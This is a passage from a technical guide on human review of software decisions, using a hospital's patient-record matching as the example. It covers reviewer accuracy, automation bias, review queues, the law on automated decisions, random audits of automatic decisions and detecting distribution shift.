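The denominator is what the errors would cost if reviewers got every pair wrong, missing every match and merging every non-match. The result is 16% for E (600 ÷ 3,720), 27% for D and only 3.75% for C. In A, B and F, even perfect reviewers cost more than the errors they prevent.

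C changes most because three quarters of its pairs are non-matches, and reviewers who are wrong 10% of the time would turn 75 of them into false merges. The hospital still needs to review C, and to review it better, because rejecting all of it automatically would miss 250 matches. That is 21% of all matches, and the hospital's limit is 1%.

Counting the software's answer as a vote improves review in both ranges and adds little work. One person reviews each pair, and a second person reviews it only if the first disagrees with the software. The majority of the three answers then decides. In E the software's answer is a match, so the hospital merges a pair unless both reviewers reject it. In C the software's answer is not a match, so the hospital merges a pair only if both reviewers accept it. The table assumes that each reviewer is wrong 10% of the time, independently of the other.

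| Range | Method | Reviews | Missed matches | False merges | Total cost |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| C | One reviewer | 1,000 | 25 | 75 | 5,000 |
| C | Second reviewer on disagreement | 1,300 | 48 | 8 | 2,150 |
| E | One reviewer | 300 | 28 | 2 | 672 |
| E | Second reviewer on disagreement | 344 | 3 | 3 | 543 |

In E, 44 extra reviews reduce errors from 30 to about 6. The second reviewer shouldn't see the first one's answer, or their mistakes will not be independent. If both reviewers misjudge the same pairs of twins, the gain will be smaller.

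### Measuring reviewers on the cases they get

Reviewers' overall accuracy is a poor guide to their accuracy in the review band, which contains the harder cases. In *Role of Human-AI Interaction in Selective Prediction*, Bondi, Koster and colleagues (2021) used photographs from wildlife cameras, which wind or heat had often triggered with no animal in view. Volunteers who labelled such photographs one at a time were right about 96% of the time. The researchers then showed 198 other people only photographs that the software had declined to classify. Without information from the software, this group was right 58.4% of the time, when guessing would give 50%. Part of the drop is probably due to less practice, and the researchers had also chosen the photographs so that the software was wrong on half of them.

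Many simulations treat every reviewer's answer as correct. Oni, Sengupta and colleagues (2026), in *Scaling large language model-assisted line-of-therapy adjudication*, had a language model work out the stages of cancer patients' treatment. In their simulations, clinicians had to review 44.6% of patients before errors on the remaining patients fell to 5% of the whole group. If the clinicians were wrong about 10% of the patients they reviewed, the total error rate would be about 9.5%.

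### Why reviewers follow the software

People tend to accept a machine's answer even when they have the evidence to see that it is wrong, which is called automation bias. In *Automation Bias in Mammography*, by Dratsch, Chen and colleagues, 27 radiologists graded 50 mammograms with suggestions they believed came from an AI system. The first ten suggestions were correct, and 12 of the next 40 were wrong.

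| Radiologists | Right when the suggestion was correct | Right when it was wrong |
|---|---|---|
| Inexperienced | 79.7% | 19.8% |
| Moderately experienced | 81.3% | 24.8% |
| Very experienced | 82.3% | 45.5% |

These figures don't compare the same mammograms with and without a suggestion, so some of the gap could be due to harder images. AuntMinnie's *Incorrect AI suggestions influence reader performance on mammography* describes a later experiment, from July 2026, that did make this comparison. Ten people read 60 cases without AI and again six weeks later with a commercial AI tool. On the 14 cancers that the tool missed, the typical reader found 71% unaided and 39% with the tool. Eye-tracking showed that readers also looked at these images slightly less closely with the tool. *Automation bias in action*, by Taib, Partridge and colleagues, appears to describe the same experiment and gives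 the readers' median experience as 14 years, so inexperience can't explain the result.

The tool's false alarms did no such harm in that study. The share of healthy cases with a false alarm that readers correctly cleared rose from 21% to 39%. False alarms did mislead inexperienced readers in *Automation bias in AI-assisted detection of cerebral aneurysms on time-of-flight MR angiography*, where nine people read brain scans. The inexperienced readers called 63% of the scans with false alarms unremarkable when unaided, but only 23% when they had the AI's findings. Very experienced readers didn't change their ratings.

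Warning people about an AI system's errors seems to help little while its wrong answer is on the screen. In an experiment reported in *Warning people about the risk of AI error*, volunteers classified samples of light and dark cells with or without a system's advice. On the kind of sample that the system got wrong, people working alone made errors 4% of the time. With the system's advice, the error rate was 32% among people who had been warned and 35% among those who had not.

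Showing reviewers the AI's answer only after they have made a first judgment may not help much either. AuntMinnieEurope's *AI can mislead radiologists* reports an experiment in which some radiologists saw the AI's answer before reading an image and others saw it after a first reading. When the AI was wrong, it misled the first group in 36.1% of cases, and readers in the second group abandoned a correct first impression in 33.9%.

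The simplest remedy is to hide the software's answer and score from reviewers. This loses little, because the software's answers are least reliable in the review band. In range D, 30% of them are wrong. Hiding the answer and score also keeps the reviewer's vote independent of the software's, which the two-reviewer method requires.

Showing reviewers the software's answer makes sense for some tasks. Lonkar (2026), in *Human-Centred, Risk-Constrained Evaluation of Financial Document Recognition*, recommends giving them the value the software read, its confidence and the part of the page the value came from. A reviewer can check an invoice total against the image in seconds. But when the task is to decide whether two records belong to the same person, neither record contains the answer, so the reviewer has nothing to check the software's answer against.

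### Telling reviewers that the software deferred

Even if the hospital hides the score, reviewers may know that the software sent them only the cases it could not decide. Bondi and colleagues tested whether knowing this affects reviewers' accuracy. Each participant judged 80 photographs, 20 each with the software's prediction, a message that the software had deferred, both, or neither. Participants were most accurate with the message alone, at 61.9%, compared with 58.4% with neither. The researchers think participants concentrated harder because they took the message to mean that the image was difficult.

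Seeing the software's prediction lowered people's average accuracy from 60.2% to 57.8%. When the prediction was shown alone and was wrong, only 41.9% of answers were right, which is worse than guessing. Wrong predictions reduced accuracy more than correct ones improved it, because people already tended to agree with the software on the images it got right.

In *Selective Prediction Reduces the Negative Effects of Automation Bias Overall*, Jabbour, Fouhey and colleagues (2025) got a less encouraging result from 259 clinicians. The cases described real patients who were struggling to breathe. Each patient could have any combination of pneumonia, heart failure and a chronic lung disease, which are treated differently. Every clinician reviewed the first three cases unaided. For the next six, some clinicians saw all the AI's predictions, while others saw a message that the model "defers to you"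 in place of certain predictions. The researchers chose which predictions to hide by looking at the true diagnoses, and 89% of the hidden ones were wrong.

| For the conditions with doubtful predictions | Correct decisions | Needed treatments missed | Unneeded treatments given |
|---|---|---|---|
| No AI | 62% | 31% | 40% |
| Predictions shown | 50% | 41% | 55% |
| Predictions hidden, clinicians told | 55% | 42% | 41% |

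Hiding the predictions removed the extra unneeded treatments but not the extra missed ones. Some clinicians may have taken the message as a sign that the condition was absent, although they had all confirmed beforehand that it did not mean this. The rate of missed treatments was 13 percentage points higher than without AI among clinicians who had never used such a tool at work, and 2 points higher among those who had. Clinicians always assessed the unaided patients first, so tiredness might also explain part of the increase.

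Record matching is closer to the wildlife task than to the clinical one, because it involves a single yes-or-no question and the software withholds its whole answer. In Jabbour and colleagues' study, clinicians could still see predictions for the patient's other conditions, which may have drawn their attention away from the hidden one. But Bondi and colleagues tested members of the public on wildlife photographs, and warned that their result might not carry over to other tasks or to experts. The hospital could try both versions on record pairs with known answers before deciding what to tell staff.

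### Missing what is rare

People also miss a larger share of targets when targets are rare. *Intrinsic motivation and false feedback reduce the low prevalence effect* describes an experiment by Jeremy Wolfe and colleagues in which people missed 7% of targets when half the images contained one and 30% when only 1% did.

Evans, Birdwell and Wolfe (2013), in *If You Don't Find It Often, You Often Don't Find It*, found the same effect among specialists. Over nine months they added 50 mammograms with cancer and 50 without to the ordinary work of a hospital's 14 breast radiologists, slowly enough that only about 1% of cases had cancer. The radiologists missed 30% of the added cancers. Six of the radiologists later read the same 100 cases in one session, where half had cancer, and missed 12% of the cancers. Seven of the 15 cancers missed in daily work were found by all six. The session also differed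 from daily work in other ways. For example, no real patients were at stake, though this should have made the radiologists less careful, if anything.

When targets are rare, people seem to want more evidence before they answer "present", in effect raising their own upper cutoff. *The role of feedback in the low-prevalence effect* (Caruso, Fox and colleagues, 2026) combined 62 comparisons from 29 publications. It found that people were much readier to answer "absent" when targets were rare, but their ability to tell targets from non-targets didn't reliably change. Small studies reported larger shifts, so the average shift is probably an overestimate.

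Triage changes how common matches and non-matches are among the pairs that staff review. Of the pairs in C, D and E, 49% are matches, so neither answer is rare. If the hospital also sent B to staff, the share of matches would fall to 25%. If it gave one clerk all of range E as a batch, only 6% of the pairs would be non-matches, and the clerk would probably start to approve false merges. Mixing the ranges in one queue avoids this without any drawback.

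*Reader bias in breast cancer screening related to cancer prevalence* points out that triage can also give radiologists a list with a higher proportion of cancers than usual, which may change how readily they call a case abnormal. Staff error rates from before triage may therefore not apply afterwards.

### Second readers and test cases

Evidence is mixed on whether adding a second reader reduces misses. Becker, Rodriguez and colleagues (2026), in *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials*, cite one study in which pairs of searchers reduced the effect of rarity and another in which they did not. *Individual differences predict low prevalence visual search performance* describes the second study, in which Wolfe and colleagues tried seven remedies. Only bursts of frequent targets with feedback helped, and they also increased false alarms.

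Becker and colleagues tested a version of that remedy that would be easier to use at work. They had 102 students look for a letter T among Ls, with a T in 10% of the ordinary displays. The students found more of the Ts in the ordinary displays when the researchers mixed 50 extra displays with a T into the 250 ordinary ones and showed them where the T was after each extra display. False alarms stayed at about 2% or less. In a second experiment with two kinds of target, the benefit depended on how often each kind appeared in the extra displays. The gain seems to come from making targets look more common, not from the feedback itself. This fits Caruso and colleagues' finding that feedback after every case worsens the effect of rarity when it keeps confirming that nothing was there.

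Airports already use test cases. Their software projects a fake gun or explosive into the X-ray image of a traveller's bag, and tells the screener it was fake as soon as they spot it. However, *Comparing Breast Screening Protocols* found that inserting test cases did not improve sensitivity over having two people screen each case.

Test pairs would help the hospital mainly by measuring reviewer error. Staff would see pairs with known answers mixed in with the real ones, without knowing which were which. If they got 30 of 300 wrong, the true error rate would probably be between 7% and 14%. To cover the errors that matter, the test pairs should include twins, changed surnames and missing Social Security numbers in every score range that goes to review. If test pairs made up 5% of the queue, they would take about six hours of staff time a day.

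Lonkar proposes recording each review as one of four outcomes: the reviewer corrects a software error, accepts a software error, changes a correct answer, or passes an ambiguous case on. A hospital that records only how often staff overrule the software can't tell whether they corrected errors or changed correct answers.

### Learning to defer

Once the hospital knows how often its reviewers are wrong on different kinds of pairs, it can use that knowledge to choose which pairs to send them. This is called learning to defer. The ideal rule is to send a case *x* to a person if:

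P(reviewer is wrong about *x*) + cost of a review < P(software is wrong about *x*)

Here all errors carry the same penalty, and a review carries a fraction of that penalty. Two fixed cutoffs give the same result as learning to defer if the reviewer's error rate is the same for every case. The twins and the changed surname both score 0.70, so fixed cutoffs treat them alike, and the software has a 30% chance of error on each. If reviewers are wrong about 35% of twins but only 5% of changed surnames, learning to defer sends them only the changed surname, because that is the only pair on which they are more accurate than the software.

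Bondi and colleagues mention two early methods for deferring cases to people. In 2017, David Madras and colleagues proposed deferring selectively to improve both accuracy and fairness. In 2020, Hussein Mozannar and David Sontag devised a training objective for a single model that both predicts and defers, so that it can focus on the cases people find hard.

Unlike the two-cutoff approach, these methods need a record of reviewers' decisions alongside the true answers for the same cases. Ordinary triage doesn't supply this record, because staff see only the pairs in the review band and the hospital never learns how they would do on the rest. The hospital would have to send them a sample of pairs from the automatic bands too, and do so again when staff or procedures change.

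A simpler option is to keep two cutoffs but choose them using reviewers' measured accuracy. Bondi and colleagues did this for their wildlife photographs. They tried many pairs of cutoffs and, among those that sent few enough images to people, kept the pair for which the software and reviewers together were most accurate. On a balanced set of images, the software alone was right 97.2% of the time and a single volunteer 96.1%. A perfect choice between the two for every image would have reached 99.4%, the most any deferral rule could achieve with that software and those volunteers.

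Such estimates rely on decisions people made before they worked with the software. Bondi and colleagues and Jabbour and colleagues both showed that people decide differently once they know a system has deferred to them. A hospital that uses old decisions to choose its cutoffs should measure its reviewers again after the system starts.

### How many reviewers the hospital needs

If 10,000 candidate pairs arrive each day, the 82% policy sends 1,800 of them to staff. At four minutes each, those reviews take 120 hours, enough to occupy 15 people for eight hours without a break. If each person spends six hours a day on reviews, the hospital needs 20 people.

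It also needs some spare capacity, because cases don't arrive evenly and some take longer than others. Bartolucci and Vivo (2026), in *Queue & AI*, apply a standard formula from queueing theory to human review of AI output:

average wait = ρ ÷ (1 − ρ) × (1 + *v*) ÷ 2 × average review time

Here ρ is the share of working time that the reviewer is busy, and *v* is the variance of review times divided by the square of their average. The formula assumes that cases arrive at random and that one reviewer, or a team acting as one, takes them in turn. The table applies it to a specialist who takes four minutes on average to review a difficult pair, with *v* = 1.

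| Share of time busy | Average wait before review |
|---|---|
| 50% | 4 minutes |
| 80% | 16 minutes |
| 90% | 36 minutes |
| 95% | 76 minutes |
| 99% | 6.6 hours |

The wait grows so sharply because a busy reviewer has little free time to catch up after a burst of cases. When a reviewer goes from 90% to 99% busy, their free time falls to a tenth of what it was and the wait becomes 11 times as long. At 100%, the queue grows without limit.

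Waits are shorter with a large team. If 16 people share the hospital's 120 hours of work, they are busy 94% of the time. If we treat them as one very fast reviewer, the formula gives an average wait of only about four minutes. But a run of busy days can still create a backlog. If the number of pairs rises by 10%, the team has 132 hours of work a day and 128 hours to do it in, so the backlog grows by 60 pairs a day until the volume falls or someone helps.

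Software errors that come back for repair add to the load. Automating range E would save 20 hours of review a day, but if each of its 18 false merges takes two hours to undo, repairs would take 36. Repairs also make working times more variable, which lengthens the wait even if the average working time falls. In one of Bartolucci and Vivo's examples, AI assistance cuts the average human time per task from 60 minutes to 51, but a few tasks need long repairs. Tasks wait longer with AI than without it unless the fully manual team would be busy more than about 76% of the time.

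Their model also predicts that busy reviewers will check less. They consider a reviewer who decides how closely to examine each AI draft, and show that it is best to skip those whose risk of error is below

cost of the reviewer's time ÷ (effectiveness of review × cost of a missed error)

When the queue is long, each minute spent on one case delays all the others, so the reviewer skips more drafts. In one simulation, making risky drafts more common raised the threshold for checking a draft from 11% to 33%. This is a prediction about rational reviewers, not a measurement of real ones, but the hospital should watch for staff under pressure approving pairs at a glance, because they would in effect be narrowing the review band without telling anyone.

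### When the queue overflows

The hospital would be safer deciding in advance which reviews to drop. It can officially narrow the band, but only as far as its error limits allow. This hospital can't narrow it at all, because the 82% policy already misses far more matches than the 1% limit permits, and automating E would exceed the limit on false merges.

The alternative is to let some pairs wait. An unreviewed pair stays as two separate files, which does the same harm as a missed match, but only until someone reviews it. The hospital could mark both files as possible duplicates, so that a doctor who opens one knows to look at the other. Reviewers should start with pairs for patients who have an appointment that day, since a delay matters most for them.

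The order of the queue matters more when review capacity is short, and the riskiest case isn't always the best one to review. In *Risk Is Not Review Value*, Park, Kim and colleagues (2026) rank cases by review value, which is the risk of error multiplied by how easy the error is to fix and how serious it is, divided by the cost of the review. They tested this on 720 answers to questions about finance and science, half of them wrong, with enough capacity to review 20%. Ranking by risk alone and ranking by review value both left about 60% of the wrong answers unreviewed. But after corrections, 88% of the wrong answers remained when cases were ranked by risk and 72% when they were ranked by review value, because more of the errors selected by review value could be fixed.

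This test simulated reviewers, using fixed rules to determine which errors they could correct. The second method also left more of the serious errors unreviewed, because they were often harder to fix. A hospital that adopted it would have to make sure that staff didn't leave dangerous merges waiting while they corrected easy duplicates.

### What the law requires of human review

In the EU, Article 22 of the General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) gives people the right not to be subject to a decision based "solely on automated processing" if it has legal or similarly significant effects on them. The exceptions are decisions that are necessary for a contract, authorised by law, or based on the person's explicit consent. Under the contract and consent exceptions, the person can still demand human intervention, give their point of view and contest the decision. The rules for health data are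 stricter.

Having a review band doesn't exempt a system from Article 22, because nobody looks at the cases in the automatic bands. If a lender automatically refuses the applicants with the lowest scores, those refusals must fall under one of the Article's exceptions, even if staff carefully review everyone in the middle. The lender could instead automate only approvals and send every possible refusal to a person. It is less clear whether merging two patient records counts as a decision with significant effects, but a hospital should take legal advice before assuming that it doesn't.

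According to guidelines from European data protection authorities, the reviewer must have the authority and competence to change the decision, and must consider all the relevant data. Routinely approving the software's answers doesn't count as human review.

The EU's Court of Justice went further in December 2023, in a case about the German credit agency SCHUFA. A lender had refused a woman a loan after getting her score from SCHUFA, which argued that it had only produced the score and that the lender had made the decision. The court held that producing the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it when deciding whether to grant the loan. Automation bias can therefore become a legal problem, because if staff nearly always follow a score they can see, a court may conclude that the score decided the case. Hiding the score from reviewers and recording how they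 reached their answers would help an operator show that the reviewers decided for themselves.

In the UK, the Data (Use and Access) Act 2025 replaced Article 22 of the UK GDPR with looser rules. It allows solely automated decisions in more situations, with safeguards that include the right to human intervention, but keeps tighter limits for sensitive data such as health records. It defines a solely automated decision as one with "no meaningful human involvement", so a decision that gets only a token review counts as solely automated in the UK too.

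The EU's AI Act adds duties for systems it classes as high-risk, including those used in hiring, credit scoring and the triage of emergency patients. Article 14 requires providers to design these systems so that people can oversee them effectively. Overseers must be able to understand the system's limits, interpret and override its output, and stop the system. They must also be able to stay aware of automation bias, which the article names explicitly, though the experiments above suggest that awareness alone won't be enough. Article 26 requires organisations that use these systems to assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority.

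Article 14 doesn't require a person to check every decision, so it is compatible with automatic bands. But for most uses of systems that identify people remotely by their faces or other biometric data, it prohibits anyone from acting on a match until at least two competent people have separately confirmed it.

The Act originally set August 2026 as the start date for most of these high-risk duties. In November 2025 the European Commission proposed delaying them, to December 2027 at the latest for uses such as hiring and credit, and to August 2028 for AI in regulated products such as medical devices. Operators should check which date now applies to their system. In the same package, the Commission proposed rewording Article 22 of the GDPR so that a contract could justify an automated decision even if a person could have made it instead.

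## Keeping the error rate in check after launch

Once the system is running, the hospital's staff learn the right answer only for the pairs they review. Under the 82% policy, they label 1,800 of every 10,000 pairs, and nobody checks the other 8,200. A doctor may discover a false merge by finding another patient's X-ray in a file. A missed match is harder to notice, because someone who opens one file has no reason to look for the other. The hospital can therefore learn of individual errors from complaints but can't use them to estimate its error rate.

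### Labels from the middle only

Researchers call this the selective-labels problem, because an earlier decision about a case determines whether anyone learns the right answer. For example, a lender finds out whether people repay only if it lends to them. *Target Recoverability under Selective Labels* (2026) credits Lakkaraju and colleagues with formalising the problem in machine learning in 2017. Medical researchers had long studied a similar problem called verification bias, in which only some patients get the definitive test, so the estimated accuracy of a cheaper test is wrong.

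In triage, the missing labels bias any later change to the cutoffs toward more automation. If the hospital retunes using only reviewed pairs, it can only narrow its review band, because labels from ranges C, D and E can show that it could safely automate more pairs but not that A, B or F should go back to staff.

Retraining on the reviewed pairs has a similar problem because they differ from the full set. Of the reviewed pairs, 49% are matches, compared with 11.7% of all pairs, and none are easy. *Performative Prediction with Selective Labels* (2026) gives an extreme example in which every accepted case turns out positive. Each round of retraining uses only these positive cases, so it pushes the model's single parameter to the highest value allowed. That value can be arbitrarily far from where the parameter would settle if every case had a label.

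*PinSieve* (Gao, Wu and colleagues, 2026) describes a Pinterest system that automatically passes low-scoring content and sends the rest to reviewers. To keep the error rate in check, the team tested monthly retraining on batches that mixed representative, uncertain and recent cases. The share of positives and the spread of scores in each batch had to stay close to those in real traffic. They used six months of past data and tested each model on the following month. With this method, passing the lower-scoring half of cases would have missed 13.3% of the low-quality content, compared with 17.7% after retraining on representative random batches.

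### Auditing the automatic bands

The remedy is to have people label a random sample of the automatically decided cases. The hospital can sample some score ranges more heavily, as long as it records each pair's chance of being picked and weights the results accordingly. Suppose 10,000 pairs arrive on each of five working days, and staff audit 200 rejected pairs a week from A and 200 from B.

| Range | Pairs a week | Audited | Missed matches found | Pairs each audited pair stands for | Estimated missed matches |
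|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 30,000 | 200 | 0 | 150 | 0 |
| B | 10,000 | 200 | 8 | 50 | 400 |

Staff also find 4,410 matches in the review band that week, and the software correctly merges about 990. The estimated missed-match rate is therefore 400 ÷ 5,800, or 6.9%, close to the true 7.4%. If the hospital counted the labels from the reject and review bands without weighting them, it would find 8 missed matches out of 4,418, or 0.2%, and would seem to be well within its 1% limit.

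A may still contain errors even though none were found. When a sample of *n* cases contains no errors, the 95% upper bound on the error rate is about 3 ÷ *n*. Here that is 1.5%, so A could contain up to 450 missed matches a week. *Who Is the Regression About?* (2026) uses this bound instead of zero when deciding where to audit next. With zero, the formula would take audits away from groups whose error rate is still unknown.

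Grouping cases by score doesn't require the scores to be accurate. As *From Self-Confidence to Statistical Accuracy* (2026) explains, the estimate is valid because of the random sampling within each group and the weighting by group size. If staff label a random 200 of a week's 1,000 automatic merges and find two errors, the hospital can put the upper bound on the error rate at about 3.1%. Without random selection, the labels would show only that the rate is between 0.2% and 80.2%, since the other 800 merges could all be right or all wrong.

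The hospital can get more out of each audit by first predicting every case's chance of error and then using the audits to correct the predictions:

estimated errors = sum of predicted chances over all cases + sum over audited cases of (actual error − predicted chance) ÷ chance of being audited

Here an actual error counts as 1 and a correct decision as 0. *Transport-Safe Evaluation of LLM Agents* (2026) uses a similar formula and notes that bad predictions make the estimate less precise but don't bias it, provided they were fitted without the case in question. When there is money for random human audits, the paper recommends them as the default over a panel of AI judges, because the evaluator controls how the audit sample is drawn.

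Auditors make mistakes too. In *Design-Based Supervised Learning with Noisy Human Labels*, Chew and Williams (2026) have an expert recheck a random part of the audit, then use the results to correct the remaining labels. In their tests, this reduced the typical error of the estimates by 10–17% compared with using only the labels the expert had checked. The hospital should also mix audited pairs into the ordinary review queue, since people tend to overlook matches when they are rare.

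### Predicting the error rate at another hospital

Weighting can also help a hospital predict how software from elsewhere will do on its own patients. Ulichney and Coston (2026), in *Beyond the Training Distribution*, combine two weights for each labelled case:

weight = how much more common such patients are at the new hospital ÷ chance that such a patient was labelled at the old one

If patients over 80 are twice as common at the new hospital as at the old one, and the old one labelled a quarter of its patients over 80, each of those labelled patients counts eight times. Ulichney and Coston add a correction, similar to the one for audits, that makes the result less sensitive to mistakes in the weights.

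Tests of the method used intensive-care records from several US hospitals and a model trained at one of them. In a simulation where older patients were at higher risk and less likely to have labels, the method's estimate was the least biased at all three hospitals with a different mix of patients. Correcting for only one of the two problems could give misleading results. The evaluation also used real laboratory tests, which doctors order only for some patients. For one heart test at two hospitals, and for low blood oxygen at one, the uncorrected error was well below the method's estimate. Nobody knows which was right, because the untested patients have no labels.

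The method requires every kind of patient to have some chance of getting a label. A triage system with no audits breaks this condition, because the chance is zero in both automatic bands. The method can then only extrapolate from the cases in the middle. It also assumes that the records contain everything that affects both the outcome and who gets a label. All the estimates Ulichney and Coston compared became biased when they added a hidden factor. For this situation, *Identification and Inference for Algorithmic Frontiers with Selective Labels* (2026) reports a range of possible values instead of one estimate. A random audit avoids the problem, because no hidden factor can influence which pairs it picks.

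### A weekly alarm

Suppose staff audit 200 automatic merges each week, and the hospital raises an alarm if five or more are false.

| True error rate in the accept band | Chance of an alarm each week |
|---|---|
| 1% | 5% |
| 2% | 37% |
| 3% | 72% |
| 6% | 99% |

If the band's error rate stays at 1%, the hospital will have two or three false alarms a year. If it jumps to 3%, there is a 92% chance of an alarm within two weeks.

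Slow changes are harder to catch. A rise to 2%, right at the limit, often goes unnoticed for a week or two. Adding up four weeks of audits helps. An alarm set to sound at 14 or more errors in 800 pairs would go off about 3% of the time if the true error rate were 1%, and about 73% of the time if it were 2%. The hospital can use both alarms, though it would get a few more false alarms.

Including the 400 rejected pairs, staff audit 600 pairs a week. At four minutes each, that takes 40 hours, compared with 600 hours of ordinary review. But 200 pairs from range A are far too few to detect small changes in its error rate. If that rate rose from 0.1% to 0.5%, the software would miss an extra 2% of all matches, yet the weekly sample would contain only 1 error on average, up from 0.2.

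### Letting the audits move the cutoff

Gibbs, Tibshirani and colleagues (2026), in *Reliable AI-Assisted Decisions via Selective Auditing*, go further and let each audit adjust the cutoff. Their system has one cutoff, on the software's confidence in its answer. People review every case below it and spot-check a random share γ of those above it. The operator sets a limit α on the share of the software's errors that escape review, and a step size η. The cutoff then moves as follows:

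- If a spot check finds an error, the cutoff rises by η × (1 − γ − α) ÷ γ.
- If a reviewer finds an error below the cutoff, it falls by η × α.
- If the software was right, the cutoff stays where it is.

With 5% spot checks, a 10% limit and a step size of 0.01, an error found by a spot check raises the cutoff by 0.17, and an error found below the cutoff lowers it by 0.001. The first step is much larger because spot checks cover only one in 20 decisions above the cutoff, so each error they find stands for 20.

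Gibbs and colleagues prove that the expected share of errors that escape differs from the limit by at most (1/η + 1/γ) divided by the expected number of errors. In this example, 1/η + 1/γ is 120. The hospital's software would get 506 of each day's 10,000 pairs wrong if it decided them all, so after about 24 working days the expected share would be within one percentage point of the limit.

This guarantee holds however the cases change over time, unlike those based on a fixed validation set. But it applies only over the long run, so a bad month can be offset by a good one. It also assumes that auditors are never wrong, is not very informative when errors are rare, and does not distinguish false merges from missed matches. A hospital with separate limits for these two errors could use the spot checks without letting the cutoff adjust automatically.

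### When matches become rarer

Suppose the hospital clears up its old duplicates, and the share of candidate pairs that match falls from 11.7% to 2%. The software scores matches and non-matches as before, and the cutoffs stay at 0.10 and 0.98.

| Per 10,000 pairs | Before | After |
|---|---|---|
| Automatic merges | 200 | 36 |
| False merges | 2 | 2.2 |
| Error in the accept band | 1.0% | 6.1% |
| Error in the reject band | 1.08% | 0.17% |
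| Missed-match rate | 7.4% | 7.4% |
| Coverage | 82% | 88% |
| Pooled error | 1.07% | 0.19% |

The number of false merges barely changes, but most of the correct merges disappear, so the accept band's error rate is now three times its 2% limit. An operator who watched only coverage and pooled error would think the system had improved.

The hospital can correct for this without new labels if it knows the new base rate. It weights each match in its old validation data by 0.17 and each non-match by 1.11, then searches for the cutoffs again. If the scores are calibrated, it can instead multiply the odds of a match by 0.155, the ratio of the new base-rate odds to the old ones. A score of 0.98 now means a probability of only 0.88, so the upper cutoff has to rise to 0.997 to correspond to a probability of 0.98 again. A lower cutoff chosen to limit the missed-match rate can stay the same.

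The hospital can estimate the new base rate from weighted audits and reviews or, if nothing else has changed, from the scores alone. The software gives scores of at least 0.50 to 71.2% of matches and 1.9% of non-matches. If 3.3% of new pairs score that high, the base rate is (3.3 − 1.9) ÷ (71.2 − 1.9), or about 2%.

Priye and colleagues tested such repairs on software that sorts requests to a voice assistant, with an error limit of 10%. When 30% of requests were out of scope, meaning that they fitted none of the available categories, the error rate under the old cutoffs rose to 24.7%. Reweighting with the true shares lowered it to 6.5%, but coverage was only 45.5%. With estimated shares, coverage was 68.7% and the error rate was 13.3%, still over the limit. So reweighting works when the operator knows the new shares, but an operator who has to estimate them should leave some margin.

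### New kinds of record

A new clinic may write names in a way the software has never processed. Certified cutoffs can fail on such new groups, as they did in Zhou and Wang's tests, and the software's confidence scores may be as high as before.

Lehmann, Gawlikowski and colleagues (2026), in *Beyond Accuracy*, found the same problem in 16 models that classify satellite and aerial images. They added artificial cloud, sensor noise and motion blur at five severity levels. Average accuracy fell from 84% on clean images to 34% at the middle level of cloud and 15% at the highest, and almost every model became overconfident.

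Abstaining on the least confident 10% of images helped less and less as the images got worse, and for the most overconfident models it eventually lowered accuracy. Excess AURC, which measures how far the ranking of images by confidence falls short of a perfect one, rose from 0.038 on clean images to 0.187 at the middle level of cloud. At the highest level, cloud covered nearly the whole picture and a person might not have recognised the scene either, but a useful confidence score would have been low enough to trigger abstention.

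Recalibrating on clean images didn't help with this. For the models trained on satellite or aerial images, temperature scaling changed the expected calibration error at the middle level of cloud from 0.400 to 0.403. Lehmann and colleagues suggest using a model's internal activity instead of its stated confidence to detect unfamiliar inputs, but they didn't test whether this makes abstention work. They also used artificial corruptions, so real cloud may do more or less damage.

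A model's confidence may measure something other than how familiar a case is. In *Abstention Spends Its Budget on Local Label Variance More Than on Novelty*, Srivastava and Kassetty (2026) trained a model to predict how readily molecules dissolve in fat. Its uncertainty was highest where similar molecules in the training data had very different values. Once they accounted for this variation, uncertainty had almost no connection with how new a molecule was, even though new molecules tended to have larger errors.

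The model also gave a range for each molecule, meant to contain the true value 90% of the time. When Srivastava and Kassetty set the width of the ranges using familiar kinds of molecule, only 84.1% of the ranges for new kinds contained the true value. When they used labelled examples of new kinds instead, 90.4% did. On a second task, predicting whether a molecule enters the brain, the method met its target either way.

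The hospital should therefore send all of a new clinic's pairs to staff at first. Their reviews provide the labels it needs to test whether the existing cutoffs are safe there.

### When the same fields mean something different

Suppose that pairs of records with the same surname, birth date and address but different first names have mostly belonged to one person using a nickname. The registration desk then starts correcting nicknames, just as the hospital opens a clinic for twins. The number of such pairs and their scores could stay the same, but most of the pairs would now belong to two people.

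Analyzing the records alone can't reveal a change that leaves the distribution of their fields the same. Any such analysis is a calculation on the fields, so its results will also have the same distribution as before. *Label-Free Detection of Governance Evidence Degradation in Risk Decision Systems* (2026) calls such changes "structurally undetectable" without labels.

Collecting more unlabelled records doesn't help. *The Label Complexity of Useful Class-Conditional Prediction Sets under Distribution Shift* (2026) compares two situations with identical inputs but different labels. Any method that ignores labels must give the same result in both, however much unlabelled data it uses. Without labels, the operator needs an extra assumption, such as that only the base rate has changed. According to *Counterfactual Model Testing Under Distribution Shift* (2026), methods that estimate accuracy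 without new labels commonly assume that the link between inputs and labels is unchanged. Those methods would miss the difference between the two situations.

Priye and colleagues simulated such a change by turning some of their software's confident correct answers into errors. At a severity of 5%, new labels brought the error rate back within the 10% limit, to 8.7%, but coverage fell to about 52%. At a severity of 10%, no cutoff passed the test, and the software had to abstain on everything. A stricter cutoff does little when the new errors are spread among the highest scores.

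Their monitor was also slow. With labels for 5% of requests, it detected a 2.5% change within 2,000 probes only 11.3% of the time. By then the software had already acted on most of the affected cases.

### Testing abstention and alarms together

In *SHIFT-JEV*, Saeed, Kumar and colleagues (2026) tested several defences on language models that choose from a list of options, such as the topic of a news story. They used fixed-order testing to set cutoffs for a 10% error limit. They then tested the models in nine changed settings, with three training runs each, for 27 tests in total. The settings included new subjects, a different mix of answers and reworded options. Each cell shows how many tests exceeded the limit, followed by average coverage.

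| Rule for abstaining | Small model | Larger model |
|---|---|---|
| Probability of the chosen option | 15, 43% | 5, 56% |
| Risk score trained to predict errors | 5, 38% | 3, 56% |
| Trained score, with a stricter cutoff for unfamiliar cases | 4, 33% | 6, 60% |
| Trained score, with the stricter cutoff for every case | 3, 33% | 2, 53% |

A better score made the most difference for the small model. Detecting unfamiliar cases and treating them more strictly added little, and treating every case strictly was safer. Saeed and colleagues noticed that treating every case strictly was safer only after seeing the results, so this rule needs a fresh test. With a 5% error limit, cutoffs certified on familiar data alone automated almost no decisions.

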